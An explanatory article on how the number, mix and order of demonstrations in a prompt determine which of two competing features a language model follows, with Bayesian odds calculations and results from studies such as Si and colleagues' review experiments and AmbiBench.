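# How the number and mix of examples in a prompt change which feature a language model follows

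## Ambiguous prompts and how a model's choice of feature is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A user writes several inputs, each followed by its answer, and then one more input without an answer. The model, which predicts how a text continues, supplies the missing answer. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or a shot. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the answer is a label, a short word or symbol that stands for a class. Few-shot prompts contain up to a few dozen demonstrations, and many-shot prompts contain many dozens to thousands.

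Gao and Gao (2026) give a simple example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompt has a dozen sentences, each with a nonsense label. A complaint about cold soup is labeled "bar", and a lovely evening with friends is labeled "foo". When the final line is about a place the writer would not visit again, the model answers "bar". The model's training did not tie these words to good and bad experiences, so the pairing must come from the prompt.

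The demonstrations in a prompt often fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example in which every input labelled 1 is a positive film review and every input labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The label might depend on sentiment (1 for positive, 0 for negative) or on topic (1 for films, 0 for restaurants). Sentiment and topic are features, properties of the input that could determine the label. Each of these reviews is an ambiguous example because its label is correct under both features, so adding more reviews of the same kind would not show which feature determines the label.

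Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, call this task ambiguity. They distinguish it from ambiguity in the input, where the task is clear but the sentence lacks the information needed to do it. An example is working out whose phone it is when a nurse hands a doctor "her phone". Their own test sentences contain the needed information, but the label X on a sentence about a duck in a canyon could stand for "mentions an animal" or "mentions an outdoor place".

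When the demonstrations in a prompt fit several features equally well, the model still answers, and the feature it follows is called its default feature. For the GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested on reviews, the default was usually sentiment. AI safety researchers worry about a similar failure in training, where correct examples can also fit a wrong rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though their designers specified the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

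### Telling the two rules apart

A positive restaurant review separates sentiment from topic. Under the sentiment rule its label is 1, and under the topic rule it is 0. A negative film review separates them too, with the labels the other way round. An experimenter can therefore show a model only ambiguous demonstrations, test it on reviews of these two sorts, and see which feature its answers match. Si and colleagues turn this into a score, the feature accuracy:

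$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

Here D_test is a set of test items on which the two features disagree, f(x) is the label the model gives to item x, and h(x) is the label that the feature h would give. The bracket is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of test items on which they match.

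Suppose a test set has 50 positive restaurant reviews and 50 negative film reviews, and the model answers 1 on 45 of the restaurant reviews and 0 on 40 of the film reviews. Those 85 answers match sentiment, so sentiment accuracy is 0.85. The other 15 match topic, so topic accuracy is 0.15. The two accuracies add up to 1 because each answer matches exactly one of the two features.

That holds only if the model must choose between the two labels. Si and colleagues ensure this by comparing the probabilities of the two label words and counting the more probable one as the model's answer. Tamkin and colleagues found that some older models, given two examples and an uninformative instruction, often answered with something other than X or Y, which matches neither feature.

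A score of 0.5 may mean that the model has no preference, but a model that answers 1 to everything also gets 0.5 on this test set, because it agrees with sentiment on all the restaurant reviews and with topic on all the film reviews. If the set held only restaurant reviews, that same model would appear to follow sentiment perfectly. Si and colleagues balance their test sets for this reason. Reporting separate scores for restaurant and film reviews would also help, since it would reveal a model that gives every review the same label.

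Feature accuracy also ignores how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. If demonstrations lower the probability of the sentiment answer from 0.99 to 0.6, the score stays the same. Gao and Gao use a finer measure, the margin, which is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other. A margin of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means one label is about seven times as probable as the other. Margins can show a model shifting toward a new feature well before any of its answers change.

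### Total, disambiguating count and mixing ratio

Examples can move a model from sentiment to topic only if some of them are disambiguating, meaning that their label is correct under one feature and wrong under the other. A positive restaurant review labelled 0 and a negative film review labelled 1 are both disambiguating. If the labels contain no mistakes, one such example is logically enough to identify the task. Tamkin and colleagues compared their models with an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples identify the task, and every model fell well short of it. Experiments are therefore needed to find how many examples a real model requires.

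Three numbers describe such a prompt: the total number of demonstrations, the number that disambiguate, and the mixing ratio, which is the share of demonstrations that support a given feature over its rival. They are easy to confuse because adding examples usually changes more than one. The following prompt has four demonstrations. The third and fourth disambiguate in favour of topic, so the mixing ratio for topic is 50%.

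```
Review: The acting is superb.              Label: 1
Review: The soup arrived cold.             Label: 0
Review: The plot makes no sense.           Label: 1
Review: The pasta was wonderful.           Label: 0
```

The next prompt contains the same four reviews and four more ambiguous ones.

```
Review: A moving, beautifully shot film.   Label: 1
Review: The waiter was rude to us.         Label: 0
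Review: The acting is superb.              Label: 1
Review: The plot makes no sense.           Label: 1
Review: The soup arrived cold.             Label: 0
Review: The pasta was wonderful.           Label: 0
Review: The funniest comedy in years.      Label: 1
Review: Stale bread and watery sauce.      Label: 0
```

The disambiguating count is still two, but the total has doubled, so the mixing ratio has dropped to 25%. Replacing two of the ambiguous reviews with disambiguating ones would restore the ratio to 50% but raise the count to four.

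The sentiment rule gets two of four labels right in the short prompt, the level expected by chance, and six of eight in the long one. Whether this difference matters depends on how a model weighs evidence. A learner that drops a rule at its first error would treat the two prompts alike, but one that tolerates occasional mislabelled examples might keep the sentiment rule in the long prompt and treat the two exceptions as noise.

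Experiments often change two of these numbers at once. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations, drawn either from an ambiguous pool or from a pool that points more firmly to one rule. Models of 30 and 235 billion parameters did better with the second pool at the same total, so the total alone cannot explain their performance. Si and colleagues also kept the total fixed, at 16, and replaced eight ambiguous examples with disambiguating ones. This raises both the count of disambiguating examples, from zero to eight, and their ratio, from zero to 50%. A change in the answers could come from either, and only an experiment that also varies the total can separate the two effects.

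### Competing features and flipped labels

The reviews labelled 0 and 1 make up a competing-feature test, in which two features of the input compete and the label words hint at neither. A flipped-label test needs only one feature. For example, all the inputs might be film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled "negative" and the unfavourable ones labelled "positive". The demonstrations then contradict the ordinary meaning of the label words, and the model can follow either.

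In flipped-label tests, a lower score can mean that a model is following the prompt more closely. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the demonstrations but kept the ordinary labels for the test items, so a model that fully follows the demonstrations scores 0%. With two classes, a score well below 50% suggests that the model learned from the prompt.

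A result from one kind of test may not carry over to the other, partly because the same mixing ratio provides different evidence in each. If half the examples in a competing-feature prompt show that the label follows topic, the other half are ambiguous and also fit topic, so one rule still explains every label. In a two-class flipped-label prompt with half the labels flipped, the other half support the ordinary rule, and the labels as a whole are no better than random.

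Competing features also require the model to select which property of the text the labels track, whereas flipped labels keep the property the same and require the model to attach familiar words to the opposite classes. Gao and Gao measured how much the words' usual meaning affects the answer by running the same prompts with natural label words and with those words exchanged, in three models of three to four billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B, one of the three, the margin for the answer that fits the demonstrations was 5.4 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, is due to the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, is due to the meaning of the words.

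Gao and Gao traced the part that follows the demonstrations to attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the prompt to another. Many of the same heads handle nonsense labels. The part that follows word meaning ran mostly through other components, which a test with neutral labels hardly involves. None of their prompts set two features against each other, so the finding covers only label words, but it still shows a large difference between the tests. Training can even change the two abilities in opposite directions. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following flipped labels.

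### What an experiment has to control

Language models favour some labels for reasons unrelated to features. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training data. The bias toward the last label (recency bias) could outweigh the bias toward the most frequent label. After three positive demonstrations and then one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

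A model's tendency to repeat the most common label or the most recent one can look like a change of feature. For example, an experimenter might add three positive restaurant reviews, all labelled 0, to the end of an ambiguous prompt with balanced labels. If the model now answers 0 to a new positive restaurant review, it may have switched to topic, or it may be repeating the label that is both most common and most recent. Testing the model on negative film reviews can distinguish these explanations, because the topic rule gives 1 for those reviews. Adding disambiguating examples in pairs, one with each label, and shuffling the prompt is safer still.

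The order of the examples matters beyond which label comes last. Zhao and colleagues raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% by reordering the examples in its prompt. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples, and results ranged from near chance to near the best available. Adding more examples did not remove this variation, and an order that worked well for one model could fail with another.

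Those models date from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones seem steadier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters along with OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. Reordering the examples changed accuracy with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and replacing them with different examples changed it only slightly more. A standard deviation gives little information about the worst case, so these figures can't be compared directly with the older extremes. Even so, a variation of 2 points is enough to hide the effect of one extra example.

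Gao and Gao offer a reason why average results can be stable while results on single prompts vary. Some attention heads favour later demonstrations, and others work against the most recent label. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence, and averaging over many random orders is a reasonable remedy.

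Zhao and colleagues proposed calibration to correct a model's general lean toward one label. They replace the test item with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and check the probability the model gives each label. In their example, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They then rescale the probabilities so that the meaningless input gets equal probabilities for each label, and apply the same correction to the real test items. Si and colleagues combine calibration with randomly ordered examples and equal numbers of each label.

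Label words are harder to neutralise, and even 0 and 1 are not quite neutral. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that models associate "0" with negative. In the review example, 0 marks the negative reviews, so this association would favour the sentiment rule and inflate sentiment accuracy. Calibration corrects a bias toward 0 that is the same for every input, but it probably does not remove the association between 0 and negative text. Pan and colleagues instead randomly assign the symbols to the classes in each prompt, so over many prompts the association helps and hinders equally. Tamkin and colleagues do the same with X and Y.

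A low feature accuracy may also mean that the model cannot learn the feature. The small models that Gao and Gao studied never learned some features, such as the third letter of a word, from the demonstrations. Before attributing a low score to a preference for the rival feature, an experimenter should check that the model can learn the neglected feature from a prompt where no other feature fits the examples.

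## Theory: how many examples an ideal learner would need

Because labels can be wrong, a careful learner doesn't fully trust a single disambiguating example, and trusts it less if the learner strongly expected the other rule at the start. Probability theory lets us calculate exactly how much the learner should trust the example.

Take the reviews labelled 0 or 1 again, and a learner that considers only two rules, topic and sentiment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

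$$\frac{P(\text{topic}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{sentiment}\mid\text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{sentiment})}\times\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{topic})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{sentiment})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which express how strongly the learner favours one rule over the other before it sees any demonstrations. Each remaining fraction is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the two rules give to the label y_i on the review x_i.

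Suppose the learner assumes that a fraction e of all labels are mistakes, with e below one half. Each rule gives probability 1 − e to the label it counts as correct and e to the other. The label of an ambiguous example is correct under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is (1 − e)/(1 − e), or 1, and any number of ambiguous examples leaves the odds unchanged. A disambiguating example that supports topic multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e.

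With e = 0.1 the multiplier is 9. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against topic, the odds for topic become 9 to 1,000 after one disambiguating example, then 81, 729 and 6,561 to 1,000. The learner first favours topic after the fourth example. With e = 0.4 the multiplier is only 1.5, so the odds are still 985 to 1,000 after seventeen examples, and the learner first favours topic after the eighteenth.

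The learner's answers change less evenly than its odds. On a new disambiguating review, the learner with e = 0.1 gives the topic label a probability of 10% before any examples, then 11%, 16%, 44%, 79% and 89% as the first five arrive. Every example carries the same evidence, but the first two hardly show. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a general formula for this S-shaped curve by applying Bayes' rule after each example. For two tasks it is

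$$p_n = \frac{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn+1} + \rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn+1}}{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn} + \rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn}}$$

Here n is the number of examples, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the new rule and its rival, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each rule assigns to the labels in the prompt. K is an efficiency coefficient that allows for a model that makes more or less than one full update per example. With P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.1 and K = 1, the formula gives the percentages above.

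### Strong priors and weak evidence

Setting the odds equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the number of disambiguating examples the learner needs:

$$n > \frac{\ln(\text{prior odds against the rule})}{\ln\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)}$$

| Assumed error rate e | Prior odds 10 to 1 against | 1,000 to 1 against | 1,000,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 18 | 35 |
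| 0.49 | 58 | 173 | 346 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, so squaring the odds, from a thousand to one to a million to one, roughly doubles it. For a learner with e = 0.1 to need a hundred examples, its prior odds would have to be about 10⁹⁵ to 1, which is far stronger than any plausible preference for sentiment. The error rate matters far more, since the evidence per example shrinks towards zero as e approaches one half. If a model needs hundreds of clean disambiguating examples, it is more likely that it learns little from each one than that it started with an extremely strong prior.

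A prior of exactly zero is the exception, because no multiplier can raise zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make this point about tasks that a model's training text never contained. For tasks that it did contain, they prove a bound with the same structure as the table:

$$\text{error} \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$$

N is the number of demonstrations, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The prior affects only β. The rate α measures how well each demonstration separates the right task from its closest rival, so a prior a thousand times less favourable requires about 6.9/α extra demonstrations. The paper's example pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so α is small. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "capital" immediately.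 The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and the ideal learner, and adding demonstrations need not shrink it.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had earlier proved the first guarantee for a finite number of examples. The required number grows polynomially with the logarithm of one over the smallest prior, and with one over the average evidence per example. The guarantee holds even if the prompt's labels are random, because in their set-up the inputs also help to reveal the task. In a competing-feature prompt, the inputs don't help if the same reviews could appear under either rule. The proof also requires the evidence per example to exceed a threshold, so it doesn't cover evidence so weak that a learner would need hundreds of examples.

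Evidence can be weak even when e is low. If only one demonstration in fifty disambiguates, a learner that needs four such examples typically needs a prompt of about 200. An inefficient learner also needs a long prompt, even if every example disambiguates. With K = 0.02 in the formula of Arora and colleagues, the number required at e = 0.1 rises from 4 to 158.

The effect of ambiguous examples depends on whether e is fixed, as it has been so far. With a fixed e, the earlier prompts of four and eight reviews, each with two disambiguating reviews in favour of topic, give the same odds. Suppose instead that the learner doesn't know the error rate and treats every value between 0 and one half as equally likely. The evidence then favours topic by about 12 to 1 in the short prompt and 31 to 1 in the long one. The four extra ambiguous reviews are evidence of careful labelling, so the two disambiguating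 labels are less likely to be errors. Ambiguous examples still cannot favour a feature by themselves, but for this learner they strengthen the evidence from the disambiguating ones.

### When examples support opposite features

A prompt may also contain disambiguating examples on both sides. An example that supports sentiment divides the odds by (1 − e)/e, so it exactly cancels one that supports topic. With a examples for topic and b for sentiment, the odds are

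$$\text{odds for topic} = \text{prior odds for topic}\times\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{a-b}$$

The examples affect the learner's odds only through the surplus, a − b. A 60:40 mix has a surplus of 2 in 10 examples and 20 in 100. To overcome prior odds of 1,000 to 1, the learner with e = 0.1 needs a surplus of 4. A 60:40 mix reaches that in 20 examples, a 51:49 mix reaches it in 200, and an even mix never does.

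This learner assumes that one label in ten is wrong, yet it becomes certain of a topic rule that gets four in ten wrong. A learner that had to estimate the error rate would be more cautious. Starting from the same prior odds, and again knowing only that the rate is below one half, it would need 9 examples if all of them supported topic but about 240 if only 60% did. Mixed labels can therefore raise the number of examples needed into the hundreds, even without an extreme prior.

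All these learners assume that a single rule produced the labels. Another learner might assume that both rules are in use, as they would be if two people with different ideas of the task had shared the labelling. It would estimate how often each rule applies. If it starts with no preference, its estimate for topic is (1 + a)/(2 + a + b), the standard formula for a coin of unknown bias, so its probabilities follow the ratio in the prompt. The next table shows the probability that each kind of learner gives to the topic label on a new disambiguating review. The single-rule learner has e = 0.1 and prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against topic.

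| Examples for topic : for sentiment | Surplus | One rule | Both rules in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 4 | 2 | 16% | 58% |
| 60 : 40 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 8 : 2 | 6 | 90% | 75% |
| 80 : 20 | 60 | 90% | 79% |

When the number of examples grows but the ratio stays at 60:40, the single-rule learner switches to topic, while the ratio-matching learner barely changes. When the ratio rises but the number of examples stays fixed, the ratio-matching learner changes almost linearly with it. The single-rule learner switches abruptly, at 70% topic in a prompt of 10 examples and at 52% in a prompt of 100.

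A ratio-matching learner's prior acts like a stock of imaginary earlier examples. If that stock holds 1 example for topic and 199 for sentiment, the learner needs 198 real examples for topic before it gives the two rules equal weight. A stock of 0.005 and 0.995 expresses the same initial preference, but one real example for topic overturns it. A strong prior can therefore make a learner need hundreds of examples if the learner has a firm belief about how often each rule applies, but not if it is choosing between fixed rules.

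To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs probabilities or sampled answers, because feature accuracy would score a ratio-matching learner at 60:40 as following topic every time. Even probabilities and samples can mislead. On disambiguating reviews, a learner that follows topic but makes mistakes 20% of the time would give each label as often as one that follows topic 80% of the time and sentiment 20%. Ambiguous test reviews would separate these learners. The first should make mistakes on them too, but the second should not, because both rules give the same label.

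Coin-flip experiments give a first hint of how real models behave. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn of a conversation, and compared each prediction with the formula above. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 100%, as a learner that settles on one answer would. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the errors to poor starting beliefs and found that the models updated those beliefs in a broadly sound way. The two studies disagree about what causes the errors, and neither tested how a model chooses between features of a text.

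### Language models as Bayesian learners

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning. In this account, a training document usually has a hidden theme, or concept, that shapes all its sentences. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding text. It does the same with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, and so completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

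In the proof, the likelihood ratio between each rival concept and the true one shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Prompts differ from ordinary documents because they jump from one unrelated example to the next. Xie and colleagues show that the learner still finds the right concept if the evidence inside each example outweighs the confusion caused by these jumps. They then trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. The models also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from their training text, as expected from the zero-prior argument.

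Training also gives a reason to expect somewhat Bayesian behavior from a language model, because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the text that actually follows. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), an earlier version of the work on unsupported tasks, uses the standard result that, with unlimited data, the predictor with the best possible score is the Bayesian one, which averages over tasks in proportion to their probability given the prompt. That predictor is the target of training, but a finite model may not reach it.

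Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that real models do not behave like Bayesian learners. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and then generates 25 more from its own predictions. Adding the generated flips to the prompt may change its estimate in a single run, but the average over many runs should stay the same, because the model has learned nothing new. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data carries no information. With 25 generated flips, most of the models passed a test of this property, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent with 100. When the test used bell-curve data, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would, which suggests that they learned less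 from each example.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which is hard to dispute as a claim about exact Bayesian learning. An ideal learner multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, and the result is the same in any order. It would therefore show none of the order effects that real models show, including models newer than those Falck and colleagues tested.

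Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the point and measure how much the departures worsen predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random binary symbols and scored the next prediction. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian reference's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. For comparison, guessing a fair coin flip gives a loss of 1 bit. With few symbols in the prompt, the predictions were also closer to the Bayesian formula than to the raw frequencies. Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over several orderings cannot raise its expected loss, which gives a theoretical reason for the usual practice of shuffling demonstrations. Their results make the odds calculation a reasonable approximation for simple sequences, but it is much less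 certain that it works as well for reviews with competing features.

The approximation may be worst when the examples are ambiguous. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on sequences from about 12,000 possible generators, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The models came close to that prediction late in a sequence, when few generators still fitted the data. At every size, they were furthest from it near the beginning, when many generators fitted. The researchers suggest that a model uses about the same amount of computation for each prediction, although weighing thousands of plausible hypotheses takes far more than weighing one. A prompt with two competing features is a milder case, at least if the model considers only those two.

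Nobody can run the same comparison with natural language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the true Bayesian answer is unknown there, so a model that computes it may look the same as one that uses a good rule of thumb. Researchers likewise infer the prior and the error rate in the odds formula from a model's behaviour, as Arora and colleagues do when they fit their curve to real models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also applies the Bayesian account to large models.

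A single crossover point is not enough for such inferences. A learner with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 and e = 0.1 switches at the fourth disambiguating example, and so does one with prior odds of 2 to 1 and e = 0.45. The first starts almost certain of sentiment and switches abruptly, while the second starts with a mild preference for sentiment and shifts gradually. An experimenter can tell them apart by measuring answer probabilities at zero, two, four and eight examples.

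## Experiments in which two features fit the examples

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on competing features, but they tested only zero and eight disambiguating examples. They used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, a base model that OpenAI had trained only to continue text, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Both models are long obsolete, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones, so it is still the main source on how features differ.

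The researchers used four kinds of task: judging the sentiment of the film and restaurant reviews, classifying online comments as toxic or not, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each case, the examples fit both the standard task and some other property of the text. For the reviews, the alternatives to sentiment were topic, length, words in capitals, the presence of "food" or "nice", and whether the review ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop.

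In the baseline condition, all 16 demonstrations were ambiguous, and in the disambiguating condition, eight of them favoured the intended feature. For each condition, Si and colleagues drew three sets of demonstrations and averaged feature accuracy over 1,200 test items. The table gives accuracy on the rival feature when they tried to move the models away from sentiment.

| Rival to sentiment | text-davinci-002, 0 examples | text-davinci-002, 8 examples | davinci, 0 examples | davinci, 8 examples |
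|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.3% | 43.9% | 99.7% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 8.0% | 56.5% |
| "Food" or "nice" | 2.2% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 36.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 1.6% | 64.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 26.9% |

Eight examples made text-davinci-002 follow topic almost completely but barely changed how often it followed punctuation, which rose from 0.9% to 2.0%, or by about 13 reviews out of 1,200. Yet the punctuation rule gave the right label for all 16 demonstrations, while the sentiment rule did so for only eight, no better than chance. By the odds calculation, a learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong would have multiplied its odds in favour of punctuation by about 43 million. It is far more likely that text-davinci-002 learned very little from each example than that it started with a preference for sentiment strong enough to outweigh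 that evidence.

Disambiguating examples shifted the base model much further towards length and punctuation than the other model, although the two started at nearly the same rates. The base model followed length on 1.6% of the test reviews before any of these examples were added and 64.8% afterwards, while the other model went from 1.4% to 23.9%. The margins might have shown a difference between the models at the start, but Si and colleagues did not report them.

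Scores near 50% are hard to interpret. When text-davinci-002 follows capitals on 43.8% of the reviews, it may be applying the capitals rule to some of them, or it may be following neither rule and guessing. Guessing is a real possibility, as suggested by the results when Si and colleagues steered davinci in the opposite direction, towards the standard tasks. They used eight disambiguating examples and left out the reviews, where davinci already followed sentiment. Average accuracy on the standard feature rose from 39.5% to 52.4%. On sentence pairs, accuracy ended between 49.7% and 54.9% against all four kinds of rival feature, which is close to chance. The examples apparently stopped davinci from following the rival features without teaching it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

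Two data points are too few to show when a model switches from one feature to another. Text-davinci-002 might have switched to topic after the first disambiguating example or only after the seventh. It might switch to punctuation at 12 examples, at 100, or never. The switch to topic could also be due to either the number of examples or the mixing ratio, since both increased together.

### Label words, instructions and explanations

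Si and colleagues compared the disambiguating examples with three other ways of indicating the intended feature, all of which kept the 16 ambiguous examples. The first replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" for length, often with a question like "Length?" in front. The second put a written instruction before the examples. The third inserted a fixed explanation before each label, such as "the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1". The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers steered the models away from the standard task on all four kinds of data.

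| Method | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight disambiguating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |
| Label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |

For the base model, the examples worked best and the instruction didn't help. For the instruction-tuned model, the examples worked least well, though they trailed label words and instructions by only about three points.

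The results behind these averages differ widely between features. The label words "short" and "long" were the most effective way to move text-davinci-002 from sentiment to length, raising accuracy to 72.3%. Explanations reached 57.4%, the disambiguating examples 23.9%, and a direct instruction to judge whether the review exceeded 40 words only 18.9%. With capitals, label words did worst, at 12.8%, while the examples and explanations both reached about 44%. With punctuation, only explanations had much effect, reaching 49.5%, compared with about 15% for instructions and 3.4% for label words.

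The contrast was most extreme in the yes-or-no questions, where one rival feature was whether the question used a form of "be" or "do". With "be" and "do" as the label words, text-davinci-002 followed this feature 99.9% of the time, up from 20.3%. Eight disambiguating examples raised the rate only to 31.1%, and an instruction lowered it to 16.5%. The label is practically a copy of a word in the question, so a model could get it right by copying instead of working out a rule from the examples.

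Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a task the model already knows, which would explain why a well-chosen label word can have more effect than eight disambiguating examples. Their results fit this idea, especially for length. But the results could also mean that eight disambiguating examples, in a prompt where the other half are ambiguous, were too few for the harder features. Testing 16, 32 and 64 disambiguating examples would have helped decide between these explanations, but the researchers note that the models could take only a small number of demonstrations, such as 16.

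### From zero to twenty examples

Tamkin and colleagues did measure a curve. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, consists of short sentences generated from templates. Each sentence has two features, either of which could determine whether its label is X or Y. AmbiBench uses three pairs of features. The first pairs whether the subject is a human or an animal with whether the place is indoors or outdoors. The second pairs the gender of a pronoun with whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and the third pairs whether the sentence contains a proper noun with whether it contains a negation.

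In each sequence, a model labeled 20 sentences one at a time. Its prompt included all the earlier sentences with their correct labels, so a single sequence gave a measurement at every number of examples from zero to 19. An instruction told the model to answer X if the sentence contained a certain category, but didn't name the category. Tamkin and colleagues ran 720 sequences per model. They also hired 96 people, 16 for each of the six features, who each did one sequence under nearly the same conditions.

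Because the program chooses the two features independently, with even odds for each value, it is possible to calculate how fast the ambiguity should disappear. The first example never settles anything. After a duck in a canyon, for example, a second sentence fits both rules if it has an animal outdoors or a human indoors. It separates them if it has an animal indoors or a human outdoors. Each of these outcomes has a probability of one half, and the same holds for every later sentence, so

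$$P(\text{still ambiguous after } n \text{ examples}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} = 2^{1-n}$$

The task is still ambiguous half the time after two examples, 6% of the time after five, and 0.2% of the time after ten. The benchmark's ideal learner, a Bayesian oracle, guesses when the task is ambiguous, so its expected accuracy after n examples is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 75% after two and 97% after five. A truly ideal learner would do slightly better, because half of the new sentences have the same label under both rules and need no guess.

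The oracle's score already allows for sequences that are still ambiguous, so the models fell short of it because they failed to use evidence in the prompt. Text-davinci-002 scored highest and clearly beat the human participants, who scored about the same as OpenAI's curie model and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo. By the end of the sequence even the smallest models always answered X or Y, so confusion about the format does not explain their poor results.

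Accuracy on AmbiBench differs from feature accuracy because the test sentences include those on which both features agree. A model that follows the wrong feature therefore gets about half of the answers right, the same as one that guesses. A model that always follows the same feature in each pair could average about 75% over the six tasks without using the disambiguating examples, because it would score 100% when the experimenters chose that feature and about 50% when they chose the other. An average curve that rises to 75% and stops would thus be weak evidence that a model can switch features.

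People also have defaults on these sentences. In a separate test, participants saw two ambiguous examples, with no category named, and a third sentence that separated the features. When the rule was negation, all of them answered correctly, even though nothing in the prompt favoured it. The models showed no such preference. When the instruction named the category, participants got perfect scores on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did almost as well. The other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci.

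AmbiBench complements the experiment on reviews by varying a different quantity. At any prompt length, about half of the sentences after the first are disambiguating, so the mixing ratio stays near 50% while the total number of sentences and the number of disambiguating ones grow together. Models, at least, also favor one feature over the other less strongly than they do with sentiment and punctuation. AmbiBench therefore shows how well a model gathers evidence from examples when it has no strong default, but provides much less information about how well it overcomes one.

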